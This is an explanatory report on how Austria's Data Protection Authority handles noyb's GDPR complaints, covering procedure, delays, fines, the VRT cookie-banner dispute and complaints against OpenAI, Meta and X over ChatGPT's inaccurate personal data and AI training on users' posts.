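# noyb and the Austrian Data Protection Authority: GDPR complaints against AI developers from Vienna

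## How a privacy complaint filed in Vienna is handled

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 25 May 2018. It gives people the right to complain to a public authority when they think a company or public body has misused their personal data. In Austria that authority is the Datenschutzbehörde (DSB) in Vienna. noyb ("none of your business"), a non-profit also in Vienna, prepares and files such complaints on behalf of individuals. It mostly targets large companies, which since 2024 have included AI developers such as OpenAI and Meta. The GDPR has no separate procedure for AI, so complaints about chatbots follow the same process as other privacy complaints.

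### The DSB and noyb

Matthias Schmidl has been the sole head of the DSB since 1 January 2024, and no minister can give him instructions. According to the Datenschutzbehörde's annual activity report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026), the authority decides complaints, opens its own investigations, receives data breach reports and works with its counterparts in other EU countries. When it finds a violation, it can order the company to end it, impose a fine, or do both. Fines require a separate procedure, run by officials who do no other casework so that they have not already formed a view of the company. In 2024 Austria also named the DSB as a fundamental-rights authority under the EU's AI Act, but this did not change its GDPR powers.

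People have a legal right to have the DSB handle complaints about their own data, and the DSB gives this work priority over everything else. Anyone may also report a suspected violation, but the authority can then choose whether to act. In 2025 its staff screened about 1,800 submissions that were not formal complaints and shelved 1,020 of them without further steps. An organisation that wants an answer therefore needs a complaint from someone whose own data are at stake.

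The Austrian lawyer Max Schrems founded noyb in 2017 and manages it without pay. He is best known for the court cases that ended two agreements on sending personal data to the United States, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020. noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists a team of about twenty, 5,400 supporting members and 460 pending cases. Its money comes from members and donors, and its institutional members include the City of Vienna and the Austrian Chamber of Labour. noyb says its legal work has led to €2 billion in fines, many of which authorities have yet to collect because of appeals.

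noyb divides its cases by purpose. In a standard-setting case the law is unclear, and noyb wants a ruling from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations bind every national court, or from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities sit together. In an enforcement action noyb considers the law clear and the company simply non-compliant, so it files in bulk and in several countries. Its 101 complaints about data transfers to the United States were of this kind. More recently it has added collective redress, meaning injunctions and class actions for consumers, which it may bring because Austria and Ireland have approved it as a "qualified entity".

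noyb looks for cases that involve a practice affecting many people, a good chance of winning and a large effect for the money spent. It also chooses where to file. Its *How We Work* describes comparing authorities and courts by "court fees, average processing time, expertise and alike", and gives Austria's half-year limit as an example of a decision deadline. Complaints also cost less than lawsuits. Location probably matters as much as any of these factors, because Article 77 GDPR lets people complain where they live, where they work or where the violation took place, and noyb's staff and trainees, who often serve as complainants, are in Vienna.

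noyb files complaints on behalf of individuals because of Article 80 GDPR. Article 80(1) allows a person to mandate a non-profit to complain for them. Article 80(2) lets each country also allow non-profits to complain without a mandate, but Austria has not taken up that option. Even if noyb finds a violation on its own, it therefore cannot file a complaint until someone whose data is at stake signs a mandate.

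### From filing to judgment

Access Now (2022), a digital rights organisation, pointed out that the GDPR defines neither a complaint nor what it means to "handle" one. The obligation to reach an outcome follows only from Article 78, on the right to go to court against an authority, and from CJEU case law that requires authorities to examine complaints with due diligence.

Under section 24 of Austria's Data Protection Act, the complainant must name the company, the facts and the right at issue, and must file within one year of learning of the violation and within three years of the event. Section 73 of the General Administrative Procedure Act requires the authority to decide without unnecessary delay, and within six months at the latest.

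The DSB sends the complaint to the company for a reply and lets the complainant respond. The company can still remedy the alleged violation until the procedure ends, for example by handing over a copy of someone's data after ignoring their request for it. The DSB then asks the complainant what is still missing. If it gets no convincing answer, it discontinues the case under section 24(6) without ruling on whether the company broke the law. Of the 3,403 domestic complaints the DSB closed in 2025, it discontinued 1,071 and issued formal decisions on 2,332.

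On 8 October 2025 the DSB issued a formal decision on a school pupil's complaint about Microsoft 365 Education, one of noyb's cases. It found that the school's management and the education ministry were jointly responsible for using the software, and that Microsoft in the United States was responsible for any data it processed for its own purposes. It ordered Microsoft to give the pupil those data and explain the purposes in understandable terms. The decision was not yet final when the DSB published its report.

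Either side can challenge a decision before the Federal Administrative Court, where one professional and two lay judges hear the case. Whoever loses there, including the DSB, can then go to the Supreme Administrative Court on points of law, or to the Constitutional Court. In an ordinary domestic case, the DSB ordered Austria's public broadcaster, ORF, in 2024 to give the "accept" and "reject" buttons of its cookie banner equal weight. noyb (2026) reported that the Federal Administrative Court upheld the order in May 2026.

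Any of these courts can pause a case and refer a question to the CJEU. One such question concerned people who file many complaints, since Article 57(4) GDPR allows an authority to refuse "excessive" requests or charge for them. In a case between the DSB and a complainant known as F R, the CJEU held on 9 January 2025 that the authority must prove an abusive intention. Twenty days later, the Supreme Administrative Court described such an intention as one where the person's decisive reasons lie outside the rights the GDPR protects, and where he would not have filed so many complaints without those reasons. Both rulings came up again in the dispute over noyb's methods described below.

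If the DSB has not decided within six months, the complainant can bring a complaint for failure to decide (*Säumnisbeschwerde*). The DSB then has up to three months to issue the decision. If it does not, the case moves to the Federal Administrative Court, which will reject the claim if the delay was not mainly the authority's fault. The court received 108 such complaints in 2025. A successful complainant can recover court fees and lawyers' costs as damages from the DSB, which paid €9,626.60 that year.

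### When the company is in another country

This procedure applies when the DSB is the authority in charge, which it often isn't. Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the "lead" authority in the country where it has its main establishment. Any other authority that receives a complaint against such a company must pass it to the lead authority, but it stays involved as a "concerned" authority and remains the complainant's point of contact.

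The DSB received 1,364 cross-border complaints in 2025, of which 1,038 fell under the one-stop shop. The other 326 concerned organisations outside the EU to which the one-stop shop did not apply, so the DSB could decide them alone. noyb's complaints are usually cross-border. Its undated list of complaints pending at the DSB has seventeen entries, thirteen of which concern foreign companies. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, noyb filed a complaint in Austria that went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

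When the Austrian authority passes a case on, Section 24(10) of the Data Protection Act pauses the six-month deadline for as long as the cross-border procedure runs. The deadline is one of the attractions of filing in Vienna, but this pause makes it much less useful against the companies noyb most wants to reach. Suing a company directly avoids the one-stop shop but usually costs more.

Concerned authorities have real influence once the lead authority has investigated and sent them a draft decision. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection", which must explain what is wrong with the draft and why it endangers people's rights. If the lead authority does not accept the objection, the dispute goes to the EDPB. The EDPB (2026) set out in its binding decision 1/2026 that it needs a two-thirds majority and has one month from the day the file is complete. It can add a second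 month for a complex case. If it still has not reached a decision, it can do so by simple majority in the following two weeks.

If the complaint is ultimately rejected, the authority that first received it issues the rejection (Article 60(8) GDPR). A complainant who filed in Vienna can then challenge the rejection in the Austrian courts.

Waiting for a lead authority can take years, but Article 66 of the GDPR provides an urgency procedure. In exceptional circumstances, when people's rights need immediate protection, a concerned authority may adopt provisional measures itself. These apply only on its own territory and for at most three months, and it must give its reasons to the other authorities, the EDPB and the European Commission. If it thinks final measures are also urgent, it can ask the EDPB for a binding decision, which is due within two weeks. The authority normally has to show urgency,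 but the GDPR presumes it when another authority has left a formal request for assistance unanswered for a month. A complainant can ask an authority to use Article 66, but the authority decides whether to do so.

### The VRT complaint

noyb's complaint against VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster in Belgium, went through nearly every stage of the cross-border procedure. It began with a scan. The Belgian DPA's *Draft Decision of 18 september 2025* (2025), written by Belgium's data protection authority, dates noyb's technical findings to 17 May 2021. On 30 May noyb sent VRT a draft complaint about its cookie banner and urged it to comply with the law. A day later noyb announced that it had sent 560 such drafts to companies in 33 countries. Software detected the violations and generated the text, and noyb's lawyers reviewed each website. VRT did not make the changes noyb proposed. On 2 August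 a Dutch-speaking trainee at noyb signed a mandate, and on 10 August noyb filed the complaint in Vienna.

The DSB forwarded the complaint to Belgium on 6 June 2023, almost twenty-two months later. Forwarding can be quicker. The Belgian DPA (2025) records that another noyb complaint, filed in Vienna on the same day as this one, reached the Dutch authority in January 2022. In June 2024 the DSB asked the Belgian authority for an update and was told there was none.

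In 2024 the Belgian DPA dismissed two noyb complaints as an abuse of the right to complain (Belgian DPA, 2026). It upheld others against the newspaper publisher Mediahuis and ordered the company to change its cookie banners. Mediahuis appealed, and on 19 March 2025 the Market Court, a section of the Brussels Court of Appeal, found that noyb had abused its rights in that case too and annulled the order. The authority then dismissed sixteen more complaints from the cookie-banner project, and in September 2025 it proposed dismissing the case against VRT as well.

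The CJEU's test for abuse has two parts. The objective part is met when someone formally satisfies a rule's conditions without fulfilling its purpose. The subjective part is met when that person created those conditions artificially to gain an advantage. The Belgian DPA thought both were present because noyb had chosen the targets and written the grievances before looking for a complainant, whereas the aggrieved person should initiate the mandate. Article 80(2) covers complaints that an organisation initiates itself, but neither Belgium nor Austria had adopted it. In the DPA's view, noyb was using its trainees to give itself a power that both countries' parliaments had withheld.

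The DSB objected within days, on 22 September 2025. The Austrian test for abuse is whether a complainant pursues a purpose unrelated to data protection, and the DSB said noyb did not. It argued that where a country has not adopted Article 80(2), noyb can hardly do anything except look for violations systematically and then file complaints. It added that complainants need screenshots and log files made during the visit to prove what a website did. The DSB conceded that someone who visits a site on purpose may have no claim to damages, but said the banner would be just as unlawful. It also said that if Belgium's view prevailed and the DSB had to issue the rejection, the Austrian courts would very probably overturn it.

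The Datenschutzbehörde (DSB) reports a growing number of abusive complaints and treats a wish for publicity as one sign of abuse. It now warns such complainants that it may refuse the case or charge a fee. noyb openly uses the media in its campaigns, so the DSB's defence of it rests on the view that noyb's publicity serves a real data protection claim.

The Belgian authority accepted that the objection was relevant and reasoned but said Belgian case law prevented it from following the objection. VRT argued that the EDPB had no power to decide because the dispute concerned a complainant's conduct rather than any breach of the GDPR by a company. The EDPB disagreed, because an objection can also concern an action an authority plans to take, including dismissing a complaint.

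On 28 May 2026 the Board decided in favour of the DSB. It said it was "obvious" that noyb had organised the complaints and played the leading role, but found that the trainee had validly mandated an organisation that fits Article 80(1) to report a suspected violation, which is the purpose of Article 77. The Board also declined to separate noyb's aims from the trainee's. According to the Board, the trainee had said in January 2026 that the visit and the complaint were the trainee's own decision. The burden of proof lay with the Belgian authority, which had offered no concrete evidence that the wishes of donors or board members were steering the case. No one had shown that noyb or the trainee sought compensation or any other financial gain.

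The last point matters most. In its March 2026 judgment in *Brillen Rottler*, the CJEU had said that meeting the formal conditions of a GDPR right does not rule out abuse, giving the example of someone who requests their data to manufacture a claim for damages. On the objective part, the Board reasoned that the purpose was fulfilled because the mandate worked, which is rather close to the formal check that the CJEU had called insufficient. But without an improper advantage, the charge of abuse fails anyway.

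The Board ordered the Belgian authority to examine the complaint on its merits and submit a new draft. The Law Society of Ireland's *McCann FitzGerald warns on cookies ruling* (2026) quotes lawyers at the Irish firm, who called this "unwelcome news" for businesses. The order covers only the VRT complaint, and the Board left itself free to judge other cases differently, even between the same parties. Nobody had appealed against the sixteen earlier dismissals, and the complainants in two parallel cases had withdrawn before the Board could rule. The Belgian DPA formally began examining the merits on 9 July 2026. By then the complaint was almost five years old, and no authority had yet ruled on whether the cookie banner was lawful.

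## Why cases take years: noyb's charges, the authority's answer and the court rulings

The Austrian six-month deadline did not run in the cross-border VRT case while Belgium was in charge of it. noyb says the DSB misses the deadline even in simple Austrian cases, closes as many as it can without a ruling and hardly ever fines anyone. The DSB acknowledges delays and attributes them to a steep rise in complaints and a shrinking staff.

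### Late decisions and early closures

In noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* (2025), Max Schrems says he has never seen the DSB decide a case within the legal deadline. He says cases commonly take three years or more, even for something as trivial as an unlawful cookie banner. In about May 2024, noyb's *DSB (Austria)*, a running list of its cases, put the average at two years and seven months for pending cases and one year and eleven months for closed ones. These averages include cases led by authorities in other countries, so they are a poor measure of the DSB's own speed. noyb's complaint against CRIF, an Austrian credit agency, is a fairer test. It had been pending for two years and seven months in about January 2026, according to *DSB Austria*, a later version of the list.

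noyb's cases are not the only slow ones. In a newsletter, the Datenschutzbehörde (2026) describes the complaint of a man whose name and address a stranger had used to order goods online. Going by its file number, the case dates from 2023. The DSB decided it on 27 January 2026, so it took at least four times as long as the law allows.

noyb also objects to the way the DSB closes cases. After a company makes a statement, noyb says, the DSB often threatens to discontinue the case unless the complainant objects within two weeks. This can happen after every statement, and a complainant who misses one letter may lose the case. The DSB also discontinues many cases because the company has complied at the last minute, sometimes after years of dispute. A company that expects this outcome can ignore requests until the DSB writes to it.

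The DSB's statistics lend this some support. It discontinued 23% of the domestic complaints it closed in 2024 and 31% in 2025. It closed 1,006 more complaints in 2025 than in 2024, and discontinuations made up just over half of that increase. But the DSB does not break down discontinuations by reason, so it is unclear how many followed late compliance.

The Federal Administrative Court has accepted the basic practice. In a case it decided on 24 April 2025, a company had erased a complainant's data during the DSB's investigation. The DSB wrote to the complainant that it considered the matter settled and would close the case informally unless it received a reasoned objection. It received no reply and closed the case. The complainant then went to court, arguing that the DSB had failed to inform them of the outcome. The court rejected the action as inadmissible because the DSB's letter had already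 informed them. The ruling doesn't settle whether two weeks is a fair time limit for someone without a lawyer to respond.

### Fines

noyb's most striking figure is that only 1.36% of the DSB's proceedings end in a fine. To get it, noyb added up the 2,389 domestic complaints, 876 cross-border complaints and 765 own-initiative investigations of 2023, which makes 4,030, and compared them with the 55 fines of that year. Schrems pointed out that Vienna alone had issued up to 7,000 fines a month for badly parked e-scooters.

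Many of the 4,030 proceedings could never have led to an Austrian fine. People in other countries had filed 443 of the cross-border complaints, and in such cases the DSB is usually only a concerned authority. In 2024, it led 19 of 194. Other complaints are unfounded. The ratio also depends heavily on how many people complain. The same calculation for 2025 gives about 0.8%, although the DSB imposed three more fines than in 2023.

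Fines come out of separate penal proceedings, which noyb left out of its total. The DSB closed 196 of these in 2023, and 28% ended in a fine. In 2025 the share was 41%. But these percentages overstate how often the DSB fines violations, because it chooses which cases to turn into penal proceedings. The fines should be compared with the number of cases in which it found a violation, which its statistics do not give. They list 1,485 formal decisions on domestic complaints in 2023. Unless the complainants lost nearly all of them, most of the violations the DSB found that year went unpunished.

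Austria is not unusual in this. Across the EU, noyb counted 1,819 fines in 140,106 proceedings in 2022, or 1.3%.

The size of the fines supports noyb's case better than their number does. The DSB's 58 fines in 2025 came to about €145,000, an average of €2,500. Those it singles out include €33,500 for a bakery business with 30 badly signposted cameras and €600 for someone who threw a guesthouse's guest books into open bins. It also fined a company €6,200 for obeying an order about its cookie banner long after the deadline.

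The DSB can impose larger fines. In August 2024 it fined IKEA €1.5 million over cameras at a Vienna store, some of which had recorded customers entering their PINs. The Federal Administrative Court upheld the fine in July 2025, but IKEA has appealed and does not have to pay while the appeal is pending. noyb often says that a single fine on Google could reach €6 billion, more than Austria's share of the cost of the Brenner Base Tunnel. That figure is 4,000 times the IKEA fine and is best read as a maximum.

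### The YouTube case

In October 2018 an Austrian user asked Google for all the data YouTube held on him. According to PPC Land's *Austrian authority orders YouTube to honor data access request*, Google referred him to its download tools and privacy policy. He received eight files, some in formats meant for computers. Google did not tell him why it used his data, how long it kept the data, who received it or what its tracking cookies had collected. noyb filed a complaint in Vienna on 18 January 2019, along with seven complaints against other streaming services.

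Thirteen days later the DSB suspended the case to find out which authority should lead it. noyb's *C014 YouTube LLC (USA)*, its log of the case, records almost four years of argument over that question. Google maintained that Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) was competent. noyb considered the American company responsible and refused to accept that responsibility had passed to Google's Irish subsidiary on 22 January 2019, four days after noyb filed the complaint.

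The DSB told noyb in October 2019 that the DPC was the lead authority and issued a formal decision on jurisdiction the following April. noyb appealed, and the Federal Administrative Court did not rule until October 2021. Meanwhile, the DPC had paused its own procedure. The DPC said noyb had requested this. In February 2022, the DPC sent the case back to the DSB because noyb still did not accept the DPC's competence. The DSB asked for an explanation, and for months neither authority dealt with the complaint. That May, noyb threatened to go to court over the "legal limbo". The DPC declared itself not competent on 17 November 2022, and two weeks later the DSB took over the case.

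By then the dispute over jurisdiction had lasted three years and ten months. The DSB took another two years and eight months to decide, although the last exchange of arguments in noyb's log dates from March 2023. On 7 August 2025 it ordered Google to give the user complete and understandable information within four weeks. It found that Google LLC in the United States had been the controller and rejected the company's argument that the request was too vague. Malay Mail (2025) reported that the DSB had confirmed the decision to the news agency AFP.

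noyb (2025) put the duration at five and a half years, but from filing to decision it was more than six and a half. noyb reported no fine, and Google could still appeal.

noyb blames Google for the delay, and the company's argument about Ireland did hold the case up. noyb's own appeal added time as well, even if the final decision bore out its view of who was responsible. The last two years and eight months are harder to blame on anyone but the DSB. It had sole charge of what noyb considered a clear-cut case, and it still took more than five times the legal limit.

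### The backlog and the budget

The DSB bases its answer mainly on numbers. The figures below for domestic complaints come from the authority, except for the third row, which is the difference between the first two.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 2,389 | 3,019 | 5,300 |
| Complaints closed | 1,978 | 2,397 | 3,403 |
| Added to the backlog | 411 | 622 | 1,897 |

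In 2025 the DSB closed 42% more complaints than the year before but received 76% more. The backlog grew by three times as much as in 2024. Over the three years it grew by 2,930 cases, which is more than ten months' work at the 2025 pace. If the DSB took complaints strictly in order, the six-month deadline for a new one would pass before anyone opened the file. The backlog of cross-border complaints filed in Austria is also growing. In 2025 the DSB closed 760 of these, little more than half as many as it received.

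The DSB suspects that people now write many complaints with chatbots such as ChatGPT. It recognises these complaints by their length and precise GDPR citations, and says they take up a lot of staff time. Some companies also delay cases. The DSB fined one company €15,200 for ignoring repeated requests for a statement in five complaint cases and for obeying an order late. In March 2025 the Federal Administrative Court confirmed that companies have a duty to cooperate, but cut the fine to €10,000.

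The authority's budget rose from €5.7 million in 2024 to €6.1 million in 2025, and was set to fall to €5.9 million in 2026. The authority kept its 51 permanent posts. The cuts mainly affected its roughly twenty trainees, most of whom it has been unable to replace since July 2025. noyb's *Budget cuts paralyse Austrian DPA* lists 53 employees and 19 trainees in 2024. At the end of 2025 the authority had 58 people, including five trainees.

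At the same time, the Datenschutzbehörde has taken on work under new laws on freedom of information, political advertising, platform work and AI. Its head, Schmidl, wrote in its newsletter that doing more with fewer people was "impossible", and that the authority could not enforce the AI Act at all without extra staff.

The DSB has cut back elsewhere to protect its work on complaints. It has shortened its telephone hours, answers written legal questions with a link to its website and comments on fewer draft laws. It opened 225 investigations on its own initiative in 2025, down from 646, partly because it now screens incoming reports first. The DSB says it will still investigate when a report gives it concrete grounds to suspect a serious violation, so noyb goes too far in concluding that the DSB "will no longer investigate companies on its own initiative".

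### The complaint to the European Commission

In September 2025 noyb and epicenter.works, another Austrian digital rights group, announced a complaint to the European Commission against Austria. *Budget cuts incapacitate Austrian DPA*, published by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, says they have filed it. They base the complaint on Article 52(4) GDPR, which requires every member state to give its data protection authority the staff and money it needs. They say Germany spends about twice as much per head on data protection authorities as Austria. They also criticise the Austrian authority's reliance on trainees, who have to leave after twelve months and take what they have learned with them. If the Commission agrees, it can open infringement proceedings against Austria.

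This complaint holds the government responsible for the shortage. Eight months earlier, Schrems had criticized the authority itself more harshly. In noyb's January statement, he supported a "decent budget" but added that "you can't just ask for a bigger budget" and then go on failing to process cases. The two positions are compatible, since an authority can be both underfunded and inefficient, but they explain different delays.

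The backlog was already growing in 2023 and 2024, before the DSB lost its trainees. By noyb's own count, the DSB's staff had risen from 43 to 60 since 2020. The cuts therefore cannot have caused the delays that noyb complained about in January 2025, though they will probably make future delays worse. Years of underfunding might have caused the earlier delays, but showing that would require comparing the DSB's caseload per employee with that of similar authorities, and noyb compares only spending per inhabitant.

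The DSB seems to think money is only part of the problem. It has asked the Ministry of Justice to change the procedural rules in the Data Protection Act so it can handle cases faster.

### Suing over the delay

Complainants are increasingly going to court over undecided cases. The Federal Administrative Court received 34 complaints for failure to decide in 2023, 56 in 2024 and 108 in 2025. Most of that rise reflects the growing number of complaints to the DSB, but the rate also rose, from 1.4 such actions per hundred domestic complaints in 2023 to 2.0 in 2025.

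noyb's own experience with this remedy was discouraging. JUSLINE's *TE Bvwg Beschluss 2024/7/22 W292 2294844-1* (2024) contains the court's order in one of its cases. noyb's client had complained to the DSB on 24 March 2022 and, with no decision after more than eight months, brought an action for failure to decide on 9 December. On 15 February 2023, before the DSB's three months to respond were over, the client withdrew the action, for reasons the court did not record.

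The DSB sent the file to the court only on 2 July 2024, almost sixteen months after the three-month period had ended. It explained that it was submitting the file because the period had expired, even though the client had withdrawn the action. The withdrawal left the court nothing to decide, so it closed the case within three weeks without ruling on whether the DSB had been too slow.

In another case published by JUSLINE, about a social media platform, the DSB told the court that it had forwarded the file late because several people had handled the case in turn. The DSB will probably have this problem often because it depends on one-year trainees.

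The remedy also puts little financial pressure on the DSB. The damages it paid in 2025 came to less than 0.2% of its budget. It had to pay another €5,639.20 because the Federal Administrative Court had been late with decisions. noyb says cases can remain pending at that court for years and almost always move forward only after an application to the Supreme Administrative Court. If so, a complainant who wins the right to take a delayed case away from the DSB may face another long delay at the court.

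### How many complaints are too many

An overloaded authority has an interest in turning some complainants away. According to noyb, the DSB had limited each person to two complaints a month and treated any more as "excessive". The complainant known as F R challenged this, which led to the CJEU's judgment of 9 January 2025 (C-416/23). noyb did not bring the case but published its criticism of the DSB on the day of the judgment.

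The CJEU ruled that complaints do not become excessive through their number alone. An authority cannot tell from the number why someone complained. A person who uses dozens of websites and apps may come across a violation every day, and each may involve a different company. Under a fixed limit of two complaints a month, the third would fail however serious it was.

noyb called the judgment a "slap in the face" for the DSB. But it also confirmed that the DSB may refuse complaints when it can prove abuse, and the DSB has since relied on it to do so. The Datenschutzbehörde's newsletter describes complainants who had given an association a blanket mandate to search for GDPR violations and pursue them. The association worked with litigation funders and promised its clients 70% of any winnings. The DSB refused to handle the complaints, because in its view they served to prepare lawsuits for money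 and not to protect anyone's data.

noyb also searches systematically for violations, and the DSB defended it for doing so in the VRT case. The difference is mainly money, since nobody there had shown that noyb or the trainee wanted any. But the DSB also described the association's approach as "activism", and that word would fit noyb at least as well.

The Austrian Data Protection Authority (DSB) probably formally refuses only a minority of the complaints it suspects are abusive. It reports that many complainants withdraw after receiving its warning about abuse, and that this frees staff for other cases. It does not mention noyb when discussing these withdrawals.

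The practice is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's ruling in C-416/23, which put the burden of proving abuse on the authority. In its warning, the DSB asks complainants to justify themselves before it has proved anything. If they withdraw, the DSB never has to prove abuse, and no court examines whether the complaint was abusive. noyb has lawyers who can answer such a letter, but a person complaining alone may well give up.

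## The complaints against AI developers and the dispute over who decides them

noyb's first complaint against an AI developer was about a date of birth. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, repeatedly gave the wrong one for a public figure, and on 29 April 2024 noyb filed a complaint with the DSB on his behalf. noyb did not name him, but Meyer (2024), in *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI’s ‘hallucinations’*, reported that it was Max Schrems, who had confirmed it himself.

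Schrems had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date and to give him a copy of his data. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could block certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but ChatGPT would then withhold everything about him. OpenAI also did not disclose what data it held on him, where they came from or who had received them. noyb therefore alleges that OpenAI breached its duty to keep personal data accurate (Article 5(1)(d) GDPR) and his right of access (Article 15). It asked the DSB to investigate, order OpenAI to comply and impose a fine.

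OpenAI had not commented when Meyer's article appeared, so its position is known mostly from noyb's quotations. OpenAI says that ChatGPT answers by predicting the most likely next words and that factual accuracy "remains an area of active research". Meyer found the technical explanation plausible, since a developer cannot simply make a trained model forget something, but did not think it was a legal defence. OpenAI also warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. It has since introduced a form for requesting the removal of personal data, but The Decoder doubted in *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism* that this would solve the problem.

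Article 5(1)(d) requires companies to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data. OpenAI could argue that no reasonable step would have fixed the date without also suppressing accurate information about a public figure. noyb's lawyer Maartje de Graaf counters that a system which cannot produce accurate results must not generate data about individuals. Taken literally, this would stop chatbots from answering any questions about people. The access claim is probably safer for noyb, because a company can keep records of its training data and name its sources even if it cannot edit the model.

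### The OpenAI case in Vienna

The DSB first attempted conciliation, on 23 May 2024 according to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The DSB said that if this failed, it would send the complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI had its main establishment. noyb asked it not to apply the one-stop shop, and on 13 June the DSB asked why. On 22 June OpenAI replied to Schrems's access request, but noyb considered the reply incomplete.

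On 22 July the DSB gave noyb two weeks to challenge a settlement, much as it does in the Austrian cases noyb complains about. The same day it issued an order withholding a letter OpenAI had sent it. On 2 August it confirmed that the letter was not confidential. According to noyb, the DSB had already sent it the full text by then, so the order probably did little harm beyond the confusion. noyb filed its objections on 5 August, two weeks after the notice.

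On 6 September 2024 the Austrian Data Protection Authority (DSB) considered that it did not have sole jurisdiction over the case. On 20 January 2025 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) moved the complaint to one of its complaint-handling units. As of about December 2025, noyb's log had no later entry. The DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists three new inquiries in 2025, none of them into OpenAI.

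### Training on users' posts

noyb's next two complaints concerned the data that companies use to train their models. On 6 June 2024 it filed a complaint in Vienna against Meta, which planned to train AI on its users' data, and similar complaints elsewhere. On 12 August it filed one against X, formerly Twitter, over the use of posts to train the Grok models of Elon Musk's company xAI. heise online's *Suspected GDPR violations* counts nine countries in which noyb complained about X.

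Neither company asked its users for consent. Both relied on legitimate interest, which requires that the company has a legitimate aim, that it needs the data for that aim, and that people's rights don't outweigh the aim. noyb gives the example of a bank's security camera. A thief won't consent to being filmed, but the bank may still have a legitimate interest in filming. When a company relies on legitimate interest, users can only object, under Article 21 GDPR.

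noyb denies that AI training qualifies. It says Meta accepts objections only from people who make them before training starts. Meta also publishes its Llama models for anyone to download, so it can hardly recall one to remove somebody's data. To show that users do not expect such training, noyb commissioned a Gallup survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI.

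The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because people can expect something they do not want. Almost 75% of those surveyed had heard of Meta's plans, which if anything supports Meta's case. noyb's point about objections is stronger. If the right to object ends when training begins, someone who finds out a month later cannot use it.

Since a company cannot easily undo training, noyb wanted authorities to stop it under the urgency procedure in Article 66, without waiting for the Irish authority. By 18 June 2024 Meta had announced that it was postponing the training, and the DSB told noyb that it planned to send the complaint to the Irish authority. According to noyb's *C081-06 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, the DSB refused to use the urgency procedure on 9 August, on the grounds that complainants have no right to demand it and that Meta had already halted the practice. The DSB forwarded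 the complaint three weeks later.

In X's case, the DSB rejected the urgency request after only eight days, on 20 August, and told noyb that it had started the cooperation procedure with the DPC as lead authority. noyb's *C087-01 Twitter International Unlimited Company* gives no reasons for the refusal. X had already agreed in the Irish courts to suspend the training, so the DSB may have reasoned as it had with Meta.

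The first refusal was reasonable at the time because Meta had paused the training. But Meta went ahead in May 2025, so the DSB could no longer say that the training had stopped. Its other reason would still apply to a new request.

### What the DPC did

The DPC got faster results than the complaints did, mostly by negotiating. In June 2024 it got Meta to agree to a pause. noyb says its complaints prompted this, while the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the DPC's intensive talks with the company. Both may be right, since Meta announced the pause within twelve days of noyb's complaints.

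The DPC then asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models and data protection, which the Board adopted in December 2024. When Meta resumed, it had improved its notices and objection procedure. It had also added technical safeguards to remove identifying details from the data and filter the model's output. The Cross-Border Data Forum commentary describes these changes as substantial. noyb replies that the authorities have still not settled whether the training is lawful.

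In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok on European users' public posts. The Cross-Border Data Forum piece calls this the first time any lead authority had used such powers over AI. X agreed to a permanent suspension and the case ended that September, again without a ruling on whether the training had been lawful.

On 11 April 2025, the DPC announced an inquiry into whether X had lawfully processed public posts to train Grok and had been open about it (Data Protection Commission, 2025). By the end of 2025, the DPC had sent X several rounds of questions and was still gathering information.

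The DPC opened this inquiry on its own initiative, separately from noyb's complaint. In June 2025, ten months after noyb filed the complaint, the DPC asked for the complainant's earlier correspondence with X's data protection officer. noyb answered that there was none. That was the last entry in noyb's log as of about September 2025.

In February 2026, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced a second Grok inquiry, this time into sexualised images of real people, including children (Data Protection Commission, 2026). In November, X stopped training models on information about third parties that its AI agent had gathered, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). On 4 December, *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) reported that several companies had dropped plans to train AI on private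 messages. The DPC told them that such training violates the GDPR.

The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) defends this way of working. The authority's supervision of AI is voluntary for companies and separate from formal inquiries, and it aims to identify risks before a product reaches the European market. This is an advantage over a complaint, which usually comes after the product is on the market. But the companies and the authority settle the terms between themselves, so a complainant gets no decision to challenge and other developers learn little about where the legal limit lies.

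Complaints in Dublin seldom end in a decision either. Of the 208 cross-border complaints the Data Protection Commission (DPC) concluded in 2025, 163 ended in an amicable resolution and six in a decision. That is a poor outlook for noyb's AI cases, because noyb wants rulings that apply to everyone. Lack of money is less of an excuse in Dublin than in Vienna. The DPC had 295 staff and a budget of €29.1 million in 2025, nearly five times the DSB's budget, although it also leads the cases against many of the largest technology companies.

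noyb also accuses the DPC of hardly enforcing the law against those companies. The DPC can point to €4.04 billion in fines since 2018. But noyb said in September 2025, as PPC Land (2026) reported, that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed. Appeals explain much of that gap, so the percentage says more about the courts than about the DPC's willingness to impose fines.

### Dublin or Vienna

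noyb's challenge to Irish jurisdiction matters most in the OpenAI case. In its own logs on Meta and X, noyb lists Irish companies as the controllers, and the argument there was about urgency. Against OpenAI it named the American company, OpenAI OpCo, LLC.

OpenAI had prepared for the question of which authority would decide complaints against it. ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* reported that the company had emailed European users to say that OpenAI Ireland Limited would provide ChatGPT to them from 15 February 2024. noyb filed its complaint ten weeks after that date. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had by then recognised the Irish company as OpenAI's European establishment, and other authorities investigating OpenAI passed their files to Dublin.

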